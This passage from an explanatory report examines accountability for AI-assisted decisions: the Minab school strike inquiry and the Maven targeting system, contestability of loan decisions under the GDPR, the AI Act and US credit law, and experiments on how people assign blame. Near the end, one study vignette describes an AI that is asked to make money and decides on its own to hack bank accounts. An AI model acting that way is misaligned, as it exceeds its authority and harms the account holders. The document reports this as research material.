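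As of June, the US government had not officially admitted causing civilian harm in Minab. President Trump first said Iran was probably responsible, but in June he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Admiral Bradley Cooper, head of US Central Command, which is in charge of the war, told Congress in May that the strike "correlated" with a US one. He also described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base. Weapons experts identified fragments from the scene as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

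A UN fact-finding mission disagreed with Cooper about the site. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, the mission's experts found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. They had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was indiscriminate and amounted to a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the mission had no published US investigation to draw on. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that, in the same report, the mission accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

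The US military has its own investigation. Officials told Reuters (2026) in March that Cooper had ordered a "15-6", an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to discipline. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. According to a CNN report published by the local station KEYT, Central Command received the findings in April but wanted to examine the events further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearing its end.

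AP (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site in Iran. That month, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By mid-September, the Pentagon had not published even preliminary findings, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed sources.

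### How the school remained a target

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had sent Central Command a code that labelled the building as military (the story also appeared in The Irish Times as *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says*, 2026). Officers at Central Command used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached the officers, or whether the agency had newer information. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on the target list as a factory.

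Later reports suggest that some people had better information. According to the technology news site The Decoder, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, the military missed an analyst's note saying that the building was a school. The article also describes flaws in two of the agency's databases, MIDB and its intended successor MARS, and a delay in moving from one to the other. Three sources told CNN that alerts in the software for developing targets had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, staff ignored these alerts for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike.

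The reports are reasonably consistent, but different outlets may have spoken to the same people, and officials in one agency have an incentive to blame another. The reports also have different implications for blame. If nobody involved in the strike had any sign that the data was wrong, the main failure lies with whoever maintained the databases. If an officer saw an alert and dismissed it, that officer had a specific reason to doubt the target. Investigators could tell the two cases apart if they had a record of which alerts appeared on whose screen.

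Even without alerts, anyone who looked up the building could have learned that it was a school. A Reuters investigation that Airwars cites found that the school had a website with photographs of pupils and appeared in a local business listing. Satellite images showed its coloured walls as early as 2018. In this respect the case is worse than the clinic example, because the school had been separate from the base for about ten years.

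Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that staff should have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. It summarises Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which says it is unclear whether anyone asked for a review of the imagery. Investigators could probably find out in minutes if the unit logged such requests.

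### Maven and the final decision

The Maven Smart System is a US military program that combines data from many sources and supports decisions about targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on it throughout the campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Washington Post cites five people who say Maven was in use. Neither statement establishes that Maven proposed this building or gave it a high priority.

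Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the mistake. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. Newser adds that AI tools are less involved with fixed sites like this one. But a Bloomberg investigation in September, citing officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review, reported overreliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

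These accounts may be compatible. Old data can enter a database without AI, and people may then fail to notice it because software has sped up the later steps. Albergotti reports that Maven can reduce hours or days of work to minutes. If commanders used that speed to approve more targets without adding people to check them, their choice about how to use AI mattered even if Maven never made an error. To test this explanation, an inquiry would need the number of targets per day, the number of staff who checked them and the time spent on each target, before and after the unit adopted Maven.

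Blaming "humans, not AI" is therefore too simple, and it can end the search before anyone identifies which humans were responsible. Amnesty International USA complains that the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pointed to a human who makes the final decision but didn't know whether or how the US had used his company's software to select targets in Iran. The Pentagon hasn't said publicly who approved the school as a target. Commanders decide on strikes, according to The Decoder, but one approval can cover a long list of targets, and the person who signed it may never have looked at the school separately.

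Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. A signature on a strike order would show who had authority, but not whether that person had time to examine the target.

### Putting the eight questions to the case

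The table below applies the required contents of an explanation to Minab. "Reportedly" marks claims from unnamed sources.

| Question | What the public knows | What remains open | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Missiles hit a working school and killed at least 157 people by Airwars' count. | The exact number of missiles and victims | Launch logs and a list of victims that both governments accept |
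| Who contributed? | Reportedly, the intelligence agency supplied old data and officers at Central Command created the coordinates. | Who they were, and whether Maven handled this target | The history of the target entry, with every person and program that changed or forwarded it |
| What did each person know, and what should they have known? | Public sources showed a school. Reportedly, there were also alerts and an analyst's note. | Who saw the alerts or the note | Images of the screens and a log of dismissed alerts |
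| What alternatives did each person have? | Reportedly, staff could have rechecked the target before the strike. | Whether they had the time and authority to delay it | Imagery requests, approval times and orders about the pace of strikes |
| Which rule applied? | The law of war requires attackers to verify targets. Reportedly, procedure required a recent recheck. | Whether anyone waived the procedure | The targeting orders in force that day, with any waivers |
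| What reasons did people give? | Reportedly, staff ignored the alerts for "expediency". | What the people who approved the target thought at the time | Reasons that they entered before the strike |
| Who had the duty to check? | The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the databases. | Which person had to recheck this entry, and who decided how many staff would do such work | Duty rosters and staffing decisions |
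| What can be repaired? | As of June, the US had admitted no civilian harm. | Whether it will compensate families, and whether it has corrected similar entries | Published findings and a list of corrections, with dates |

The public can answer only the first question with much confidence. The Pentagon may be able to answer most of the others from records it already has, and publishing those records would close the gaps that come from secrecy. Other gaps may be permanent. If nobody stored what the officers' screens showed, the inquiry has to rely on sworn statements from people who know its findings could end their careers.

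Staffing is also a question well outside Central Command. Amnesty says that in 2025 the Trump administration slashed the Pentagon's programmes to reduce civilian harm. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Neither report shows that more staff would have caught this error, so an inquiry would have to find out whether the people who left used to do the checks that failed.

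### What the law needs to know

According to Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the preliminary evidence indicates that the school was the intended target of a precision attack and wasn't hit by accident. If so, lawyers can't treat the deaths as incidental damage and weigh them against the military value of the base. They have to ask why the attackers believed that the school was a military target and how they checked.

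State responsibility requires less evidence about individuals. A state is responsible when its conduct, including that of its armed forces, breaches an international obligation. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If the US had the means to recheck the building and didn't, a court could find a breach without knowing which officer should have rechecked it. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, examine US accountability under this body of law.

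A criminal case against an individual also has to establish what that person did and what they knew or intended. According to the Asser Institute, the strike could be a war crime if someone wilfully directed it at civilians or civilian objects, or if it was indiscriminate. The UN mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and that the US struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". But the mission attributes this awareness to a country. An analyst may have known about the school while the officer who approved the strike did not. A prosecutor would have to find one person who was aware of the risk and took part in the attack.

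Courts also differ on whether recklessness is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the US nor Iran is a member of that court. A log showing that a named officer dismissed a warning about this building would be some of the strongest evidence a prosecutor could have of recklessness. A log could also clear an officer by showing that they never received the warning.

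Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to take the strike seriously to learn, reform and prevent the next failure. For this, investigators need evidence about databases, workloads and procedures, even when that evidence would not convict anyone.

### Changes since the strike

Some targeting experts hope that more automation will reduce such errors. The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person for review. It also reports that the Pentagon has since moved in this direction with an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

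An automatic comparison might well have caught the school, which was easy to find online. But if CNN's sources are right, the existing software had already warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and they carried on. Another alert would help only if someone had to deal with it. The software could block approval of a target until a named person has rechecked it or entered a reason for going ahead, and send a copy of that reason to someone outside the chain of command.

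## Letting affected people question and challenge a decision

The organisation keeps the decision record. A person turned down by a bank usually gets only a letter, and what she can do next depends on what it contains. Advice on improving her finances won't help much if the bank confused her with someone else.

### Three purposes of an explanation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve: justification, recourse and contestability.

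Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all, which depends on whether the model is reliable, fair and legitimate. Experts have to establish this, and applicants can reasonably expect assurance that they have done so. Others use the word more broadly, as in Coeckelbergh's example of a prisoner who wants the judge to justify a particular sentence.

Recourse means telling people how to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. This advice assumes that the rejection was correct.

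Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. An applicant who suspects that a decision was wrong has to find the error, and the organisation may not want her to find it.

A single counterfactual explanation, like the one about the internship, is unlikely to serve both recourse and contestability. This is because an explanation meant for recourse must cite something the applicant can change, such as her work experience, but the strongest grounds for a challenge often involve things she can't change, such as her race or age.

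### Finding the right counterfactual

Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. More experience might also have got him one, but knowing that wouldn't have helped his case. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose one that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

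Disclosing whether a decision depends on protected characteristics takes many more checks as the number of characteristics grows. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two characteristics therefore require three checks, one for each change alone and one for both together. If each characteristic has only one alternative value, five characteristics require 2⁵ − 1 = 31 checks.

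Even the right counterfactual may mean nothing to someone without specialist knowledge. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can challenge the prediction on this basis only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

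Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. Case workers cost money, and well-off applicants may be better at using what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote make a philosophical argument for the proposal and haven't tested it with applicants.

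They also assume that the software decides alone. When the software only makes a recommendation, the affected person also has to know what the operator did with it, because an operator can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask which evidence should be enough to overturn a decision. They judge decision-makers by their own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't see the future, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above a threshold. In symbols, it approves if

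p̂(x) > τ

where *x* is the applicant's recorded data, p̂(x) is the model's estimate and τ is the threshold. The true probability for people with those features is p(x), which nobody knows. The decision can go wrong at four levels, with the strongest grounds for a challenge at the top of the table.

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would in fact have repaid. | Facts the model never considered |
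| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features put her above the threshold. | Errors in her data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for her or for someone similar. | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Local inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or for someone similar. | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

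Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a real data set of 1,000 German credit records. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved a loan of 1,382 marks.

**Local inaccuracy.** LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so for applications like this one the model's estimate of the chance of repayment tended to rise with the amount requested. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to repay. If they are right, the estimate is wrong for some similar applications. But the error may not change whether refusal is correct. If the bank requires 60% and the model estimates 50% when the true figure is 45%, the bank should still refuse the loan.

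The model refused the applicant a loan of 1,344 marks, but the counterfactual shows that it would have approved a request for 1,382. If applications this similar deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. The applicant will say the bank should have approved the smaller loan. The bank can reply that it would have been wrong to approve the larger one, and correct the inconsistency by refusing both.

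Explanations therefore reach only the lowest two levels, even when the intuition is correct. Intuitions can also be wrong. A bank may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. The example does use a poor model. It was right 68% of the time on test data, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A better model would probably produce fewer such oddities, but any that remained would still not show which decision was wrong.

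**Epistemic contestability.** Suppose the model estimated the applicant's chance of repaying at 55%. She asks for her data and finds a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. Without it, the model's estimate rises to 70%. The bank then has to approve the loan or admit that it doesn't trust the model.

If her data is correct, she can ask what equally good models would have decided. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 approve her while 40 refuse. If approval is correct, 40% of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 60% are. Either way, a model chosen at random from this group has at least a 40% chance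 of being wrong about her. The general formula for this minimum is

min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is evidence about her own case, so it reaches a higher level than an oddity in a similar case. But the 40% measures how unreliable the bank's way of choosing a model is for her, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. The formula also gives the same minimum of 5% whether 95 models would approve an applicant or 95 would refuse, although the applicant has much stronger grounds for complaint in the first case. A bank should therefore report both the share of models that would approve and the share that would refuse.

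**Normative contestability.** The applicant can't prove in advance that she will repay. The closest she can get is relevant evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if a bank makes the best possible use of its information, more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The bank therefore has good reason to read the contract, but its model can't process it, so she has to persuade a person that it matters.

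This level is easier to reach when the disputed fact lies in the past. A student flagged by software for cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Someone can also establish at the time whether a building is a clinic.

The two papers seem to disagree about counterfactuals because they set different standards. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. A counterfactual can justify a review and also point to better evidence. If Yaojun or his case worker learns that veganism affected the prediction, they can see that his thalassemia is relevant, and his diagnosis is evidence of the strongest kind.

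Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside ethical objections. For example, an applicant who would have got the loan if she had been white has a serious complaint even if the model's estimate was accurate.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

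The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good.

Under the ruling, summarised in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, may be appropriate. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to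 the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

Article 22 covers only automated decisions, so it doesn't apply when a system supports a loan officer who really makes the decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't avoid Article 22 just by passing a score to someone else.

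Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to query the model and learn how uncertain its prediction about them was. They present this as an interpretation, so an applicant can't rely on it. Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, but an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

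### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. It gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply if other EU law already provides the same right.

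BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by Europe's main consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise breaches of the law, such as poor human oversight. It also recommends that organisations explain decisions without being asked, and give reasons when they refuse a request for an explanation. Article 86, as worded, requires much less.

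It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. But an amending regulation from July, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed those rules but not Article 86.

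The bank could also argue that, under the same amendment, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts an old, unchanged credit model from Article 86 as well. Public authorities, however, must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030. In June, IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the European Commission and the EU's data protection board were drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, and might adopt a final version by the end of the year.

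The Act's logging duties start on the same delayed dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems will then have to record events automatically, and the organisations that supply and use them will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The general rule doesn't explicitly require the log to show what was on the operator's screen or why the operator agreed. Six months may also be too short, since an applicant may not suspect discrimination until she has compared her case with others.

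None of this helps the people in the clinic example, because Article 2 of the Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a hospital uses the same software to choose patients, the Act can apply to that use.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

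But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The official commentary lets the lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If a fifth, unlisted reason was enough for a refusal by itself, someone who fixes the four listed ones will be refused again, like the family in Arunkumar's housing example.

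If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to name the agency that supplied the report and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also include the score and the key factors that lowered it. These details make wrong data easier to find, but neither law gives her a general right to have the lender reconsider.

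| Law | What it requires | What it doesn't expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Which data the software used, how it used them, and a way to contest an automated decision | The name of a responsible person, or whether similar models disagree |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A list of the data used, a route of appeal, or evidence that would change the result |
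| AI Act, logging | Automatic records of events | A copy for the affected person |
| US credit law | Specific main reasons, and details of any credit report used | How each reason counted, who decided, or a route of appeal |

### Writing a notice that people can use

An organisation can meet these minimum requirements and still send a notice that nobody can act on. A better notice has six parts, shown here for the loan refusal.

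| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The result, its date, and what the software and the person each did | "On 3 December we refused your loan. Software estimated a 55% chance that you would repay. We require more than 60%. A loan officer reviewed the estimate and agreed." |
| Main grounds | Every ground that was enough for refusal, and how it counted | "A missed payment in March lowered the estimate from 70% to 55%." |
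| Data used | The applicant's record, with the source and date of each entry | "The missed payment comes from a credit agency's report of 1 December." |
| Responsible person | Someone who can answer questions and has authority over the decision | "Anna Weber, head of lending, is responsible for this decision." |
| Route of appeal | How to appeal, the deadlines, who will review the case, and where to complain next | "Reply by 15 January. An officer who did not handle your application will answer within 14 days." |
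| Evidence that would change the result | What would correct the data or add something the model did not consider | "Send proof that the payment was not yours, or a contract showing a higher income. Of 100 similar models, 60 would have approved you." |

People should have a chance to raise problems before the decision is made. Huang and Grote point out that the simplest way to catch wrong data is to show applicants their records and ask whether everything is correct. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the same error, but only if it included the wrong entry.

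Next, the organisation should test the grounds it plans to state. It can correct each one in the model and check whether the result changes, first separately and then together. If the applicant would still be refused with every stated ground corrected, the notice is incomplete. Staff also have to check whether the loan officer relied on something outside the model, such as a conversation with the applicant. If so, the notice should mention it.

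The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision and enough time to read new evidence. Rerunning the model on the same data would only repeat the answer, but staff should rerun it if the applicant corrects an entry. If she sends evidence that the model can't use, a person has to weigh it and explain in writing why it was or wasn't enough. Advice on improving her chances next time should go under a separate heading, so that she doesn't mistake it for confirmation that the refusal was correct.

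The organisation should count how many people appeal and how many succeed. Few appeals may mean that the decisions are good, or that people don't understand the notice. To find out which, it can have independent staff review a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If they overturn many, the notices aren't working.

An armed force can't send a notice to the people inside a building it plans to attack, and no appeal can reverse a strike, so the chance to contest has to come earlier. Clinic staff or an aid organisation could report the building's location and ask for confirmation that it is on the list of protected sites. In the clinic example, that report would have been the evidence that changed the result.

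## Testing whether explanations lead people to blame fairly

Readers can blame the wrong person even when an organisation states every required fact. Some researchers expect explanations to make such mistakes more likely. Psychologists have tested parts of that prediction, mostly by asking members of the public to assign blame in short fictional stories.

### Why explanations might misdirect blame

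Lima and colleagues (2022) give two reasons to suspect that post-hoc explanations draw blame towards software. Blame is a response to the reasons someone acted on, and an explanation makes software appear to have acted on reasons of its own. An explanation can also make software seem more competent than it is, and people blame an agent more if they think it could have prevented the harm.

An explanation may also lead people to blame the affected person, if it falsely suggests that she controlled the result. For example, a bank may tell a woman that it refused her loan for lack of collateral when she has no way of getting any. Developers choose what the explanation mentions, so they can direct attention to the software or the applicant and away from themselves. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect act.

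Lima and colleagues recommend that a team first ask whether the decision needs an explanation, and that it prefer readable models, which keep the developers' role visible. If the team uses post-hoc explanations, these shouldn't present the software as an agent, and the law might require a statement that it isn't one. The team should test its explanations on the people who will use the system and on those it will affect. It should also settle everyone's duties before deployment. Lima and colleagues want legislators to make those duties binding, because a company could otherwise use explanations to look ethical and avoid regulation.

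Most of this advice is good whether or not the prediction is right. The preference for readable models depends more on the prediction, so it matters whether people really react this way.

### Experiments on explanation and blame

A year later, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, who had co-written the paper, tested the idea. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports their three studies, with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read that an AI system had rejected Taylor, who had applied to be a software developer. The decision came with no explanation, with the explanation that Taylor lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was rejected because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring company deserved, from 0 to 6.

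The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much blame any party received. The explanation about gender raised blame of the developer and the company, but not of the system. Differences between the three versions accounted for 17% of the variation in blame of the developer and 8% for the company.

The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, were set in a hospital. An AI system classed Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after eight hours she either received medication or died. Her death mainly raised blame of the hospital, accounting for 7% and 8% of the variation once the other factors were set aside. A discriminatory explanation mainly raised blame of the developer, accounting for 6% and 7%. When the researchers pooled all three studies, simply giving an explanation did not affect how much people blamed anyone.

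How much people blamed the system depended largely on whether they thought a machine could be blamed. The researchers sorted participants' written reasons into types, such as "it was only following its programming". A statistical model that included these types explained 44% of the variation in blame of the system, compared with 3% for a model without them. People who stressed the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more, which is evidence against the fear that developers escape blame when people blame software.

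The pooled studies had about 384 people for each type of explanation, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. A one-sentence explanation like these therefore probably has little effect by itself. But nobody asked participants how much blame Taylor deserved, and none of the explanations she received included what would have changed the result, so the prediction about affected people remains untested. The results are also consistent with agency laundering. If a system rejected Taylor because of her gender but gave her experience as the reason, its developer would presumably get no more blame than one whose system gave no explanation.

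*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that put people in the operator's position. In the first, 410 people judged whether mushrooms in 15 photographs were edible, with advice from an app. About half also saw explanations, consisting of a heatmap and similar example pictures. Everyone then imagined following the app's advice and giving a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. Contrary to the prediction, those who had seen explanations blamed the AI less, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.15 for the others, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Self-blame did not differ significantly.

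A second experiment with 501 people didn't replicate the result. It compared three kinds of visual explanation with no explanation, and none of the three significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves. Each group had only about 125 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the first one. The three groups with explanations did blame the AI slightly less, by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations.

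The two teams' experiments differ in ways that could matter. In the stories about Taylor, the software decided alone and participants were outside observers. In the mushroom experiments, participants had used the app themselves and imagined making the fatal choice. They had also seen explanations for a series of pictures rather than a single sentence, and some of those explanations may have looked wrong. An operator who has seen an app highlight the wrong part of a mushroom may find it harder to say afterwards that the app misled them.

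Neither team tested the situation in the clinic example, where a better explanation would have given the analyst a chance to catch the mistake. In the mushroom experiments, the poisonous mushroom existed only in the story, so people never saw an explanation for it. Those who read about Taylor saw the explanation for her case, but there was no operator who could have acted on it.

In the second mushroom experiment, people who held the AI responsible for its actions blamed it more (a correlation of 0.30), and people who thought they could have spotted the error blamed themselves slightly more (0.17). In their written answers, most people justified blame by saying what someone should or could have done, such as showing the mushroom to an expert. These results fit the path model of blame, but correlations can't show that a belief about duty caused the blame. Blame of the AI was unrelated to self-blame,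 so there was little sign that people were using the app as a scapegoat. Blame of the AI was closely related to blame of the developers (0.63), as in the studies about Taylor.

### Other influences on blame

If explanations have small effects, a team also needs to know what has larger ones. One candidate is whether the operator followed the system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded most of the others for failing comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. Software recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

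| Software's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Five times the standard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants judged doctors least reasonable when they rejected advice to give the standard dose, rating them 1.14 standard deviations below doctors who accepted the same advice. More surprisingly, doctors who rejected advice to give an unusual dose and gave the standard one were rated 0.31 standard deviations below doctors who followed the software's advice and gave the unusual dose. Real jurors would hear experts argue for and against the advice, and might judge differently. But if operators expect to be judged like this, they have a reason to approve whatever the system recommends, which is what human oversight is supposed to prevent.

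When people decide how much to punish a selfish choice, the content of the advice behind it may matter more than whether the advice came from software. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from the language model GPT-4. A further 633 people, representative of the US population, could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them, and each point spent took three from the person punished.

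Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had acted selfishly without advice. They spent 4.34 points if the person had been advised to act selfishly, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. These amounts differ from punishment without advice by only about 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations, respectively. Punishment did not differ significantly between human and AI advice. But when asked to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and an adviser whose advice had been followed, the same participants assigned slightly less to an AI adviser than to a human one. People's stated judgments of responsibility can therefore differ from how they punish, though part of the gap may arise because participants could punish only the decision-maker.

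Other experiments support the worry about moral crumple zones. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that made a serious mistake processing bank loans, but weren't told which member had caused it. They then divided responsibility between the two on a slider. They assigned the human employee between 0.24 and 0.71 standard deviations more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. The belief that AI has less autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured this belief.

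Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees could be blamed unfairly for the system's faults. The slider may exaggerate the problem, because it gave participants no way to blame a manager, supplier or developer. Someone who thought that software can't be responsible had to give its share to the employee. An inquiry that considers only the analyst and the system would make the same mistake. The studies also covered only bank lending, and the researchers did not register their analyses in advance.

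People don't always blame the human more than the machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. In one story, a user asked an AI system to make money and it decided to hack bank accounts. The 50 people who read this version gave the system 78 points on average and the user 45. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, a different group gave the system 47 and the user 87. Autonomy could explain why the system gets more blame in the first version while the employee gets more in the lending studies, since the hacking software chose its own methods and the loan software was an assistant.

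They also found that blame of the user fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan, even though the user had done the same thing in both stories. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered ratings of the user, but hardly affected those of the AI. The comparisons used groups recruited for different studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, an armed force might be able to reduce blame of its commanders just by describing its software in more detail.

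The list of parties that people can blame also affects victims. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm from generative AI. In one, criminals faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from the victim's online videos. Jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated.

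### What stories and laypeople can show

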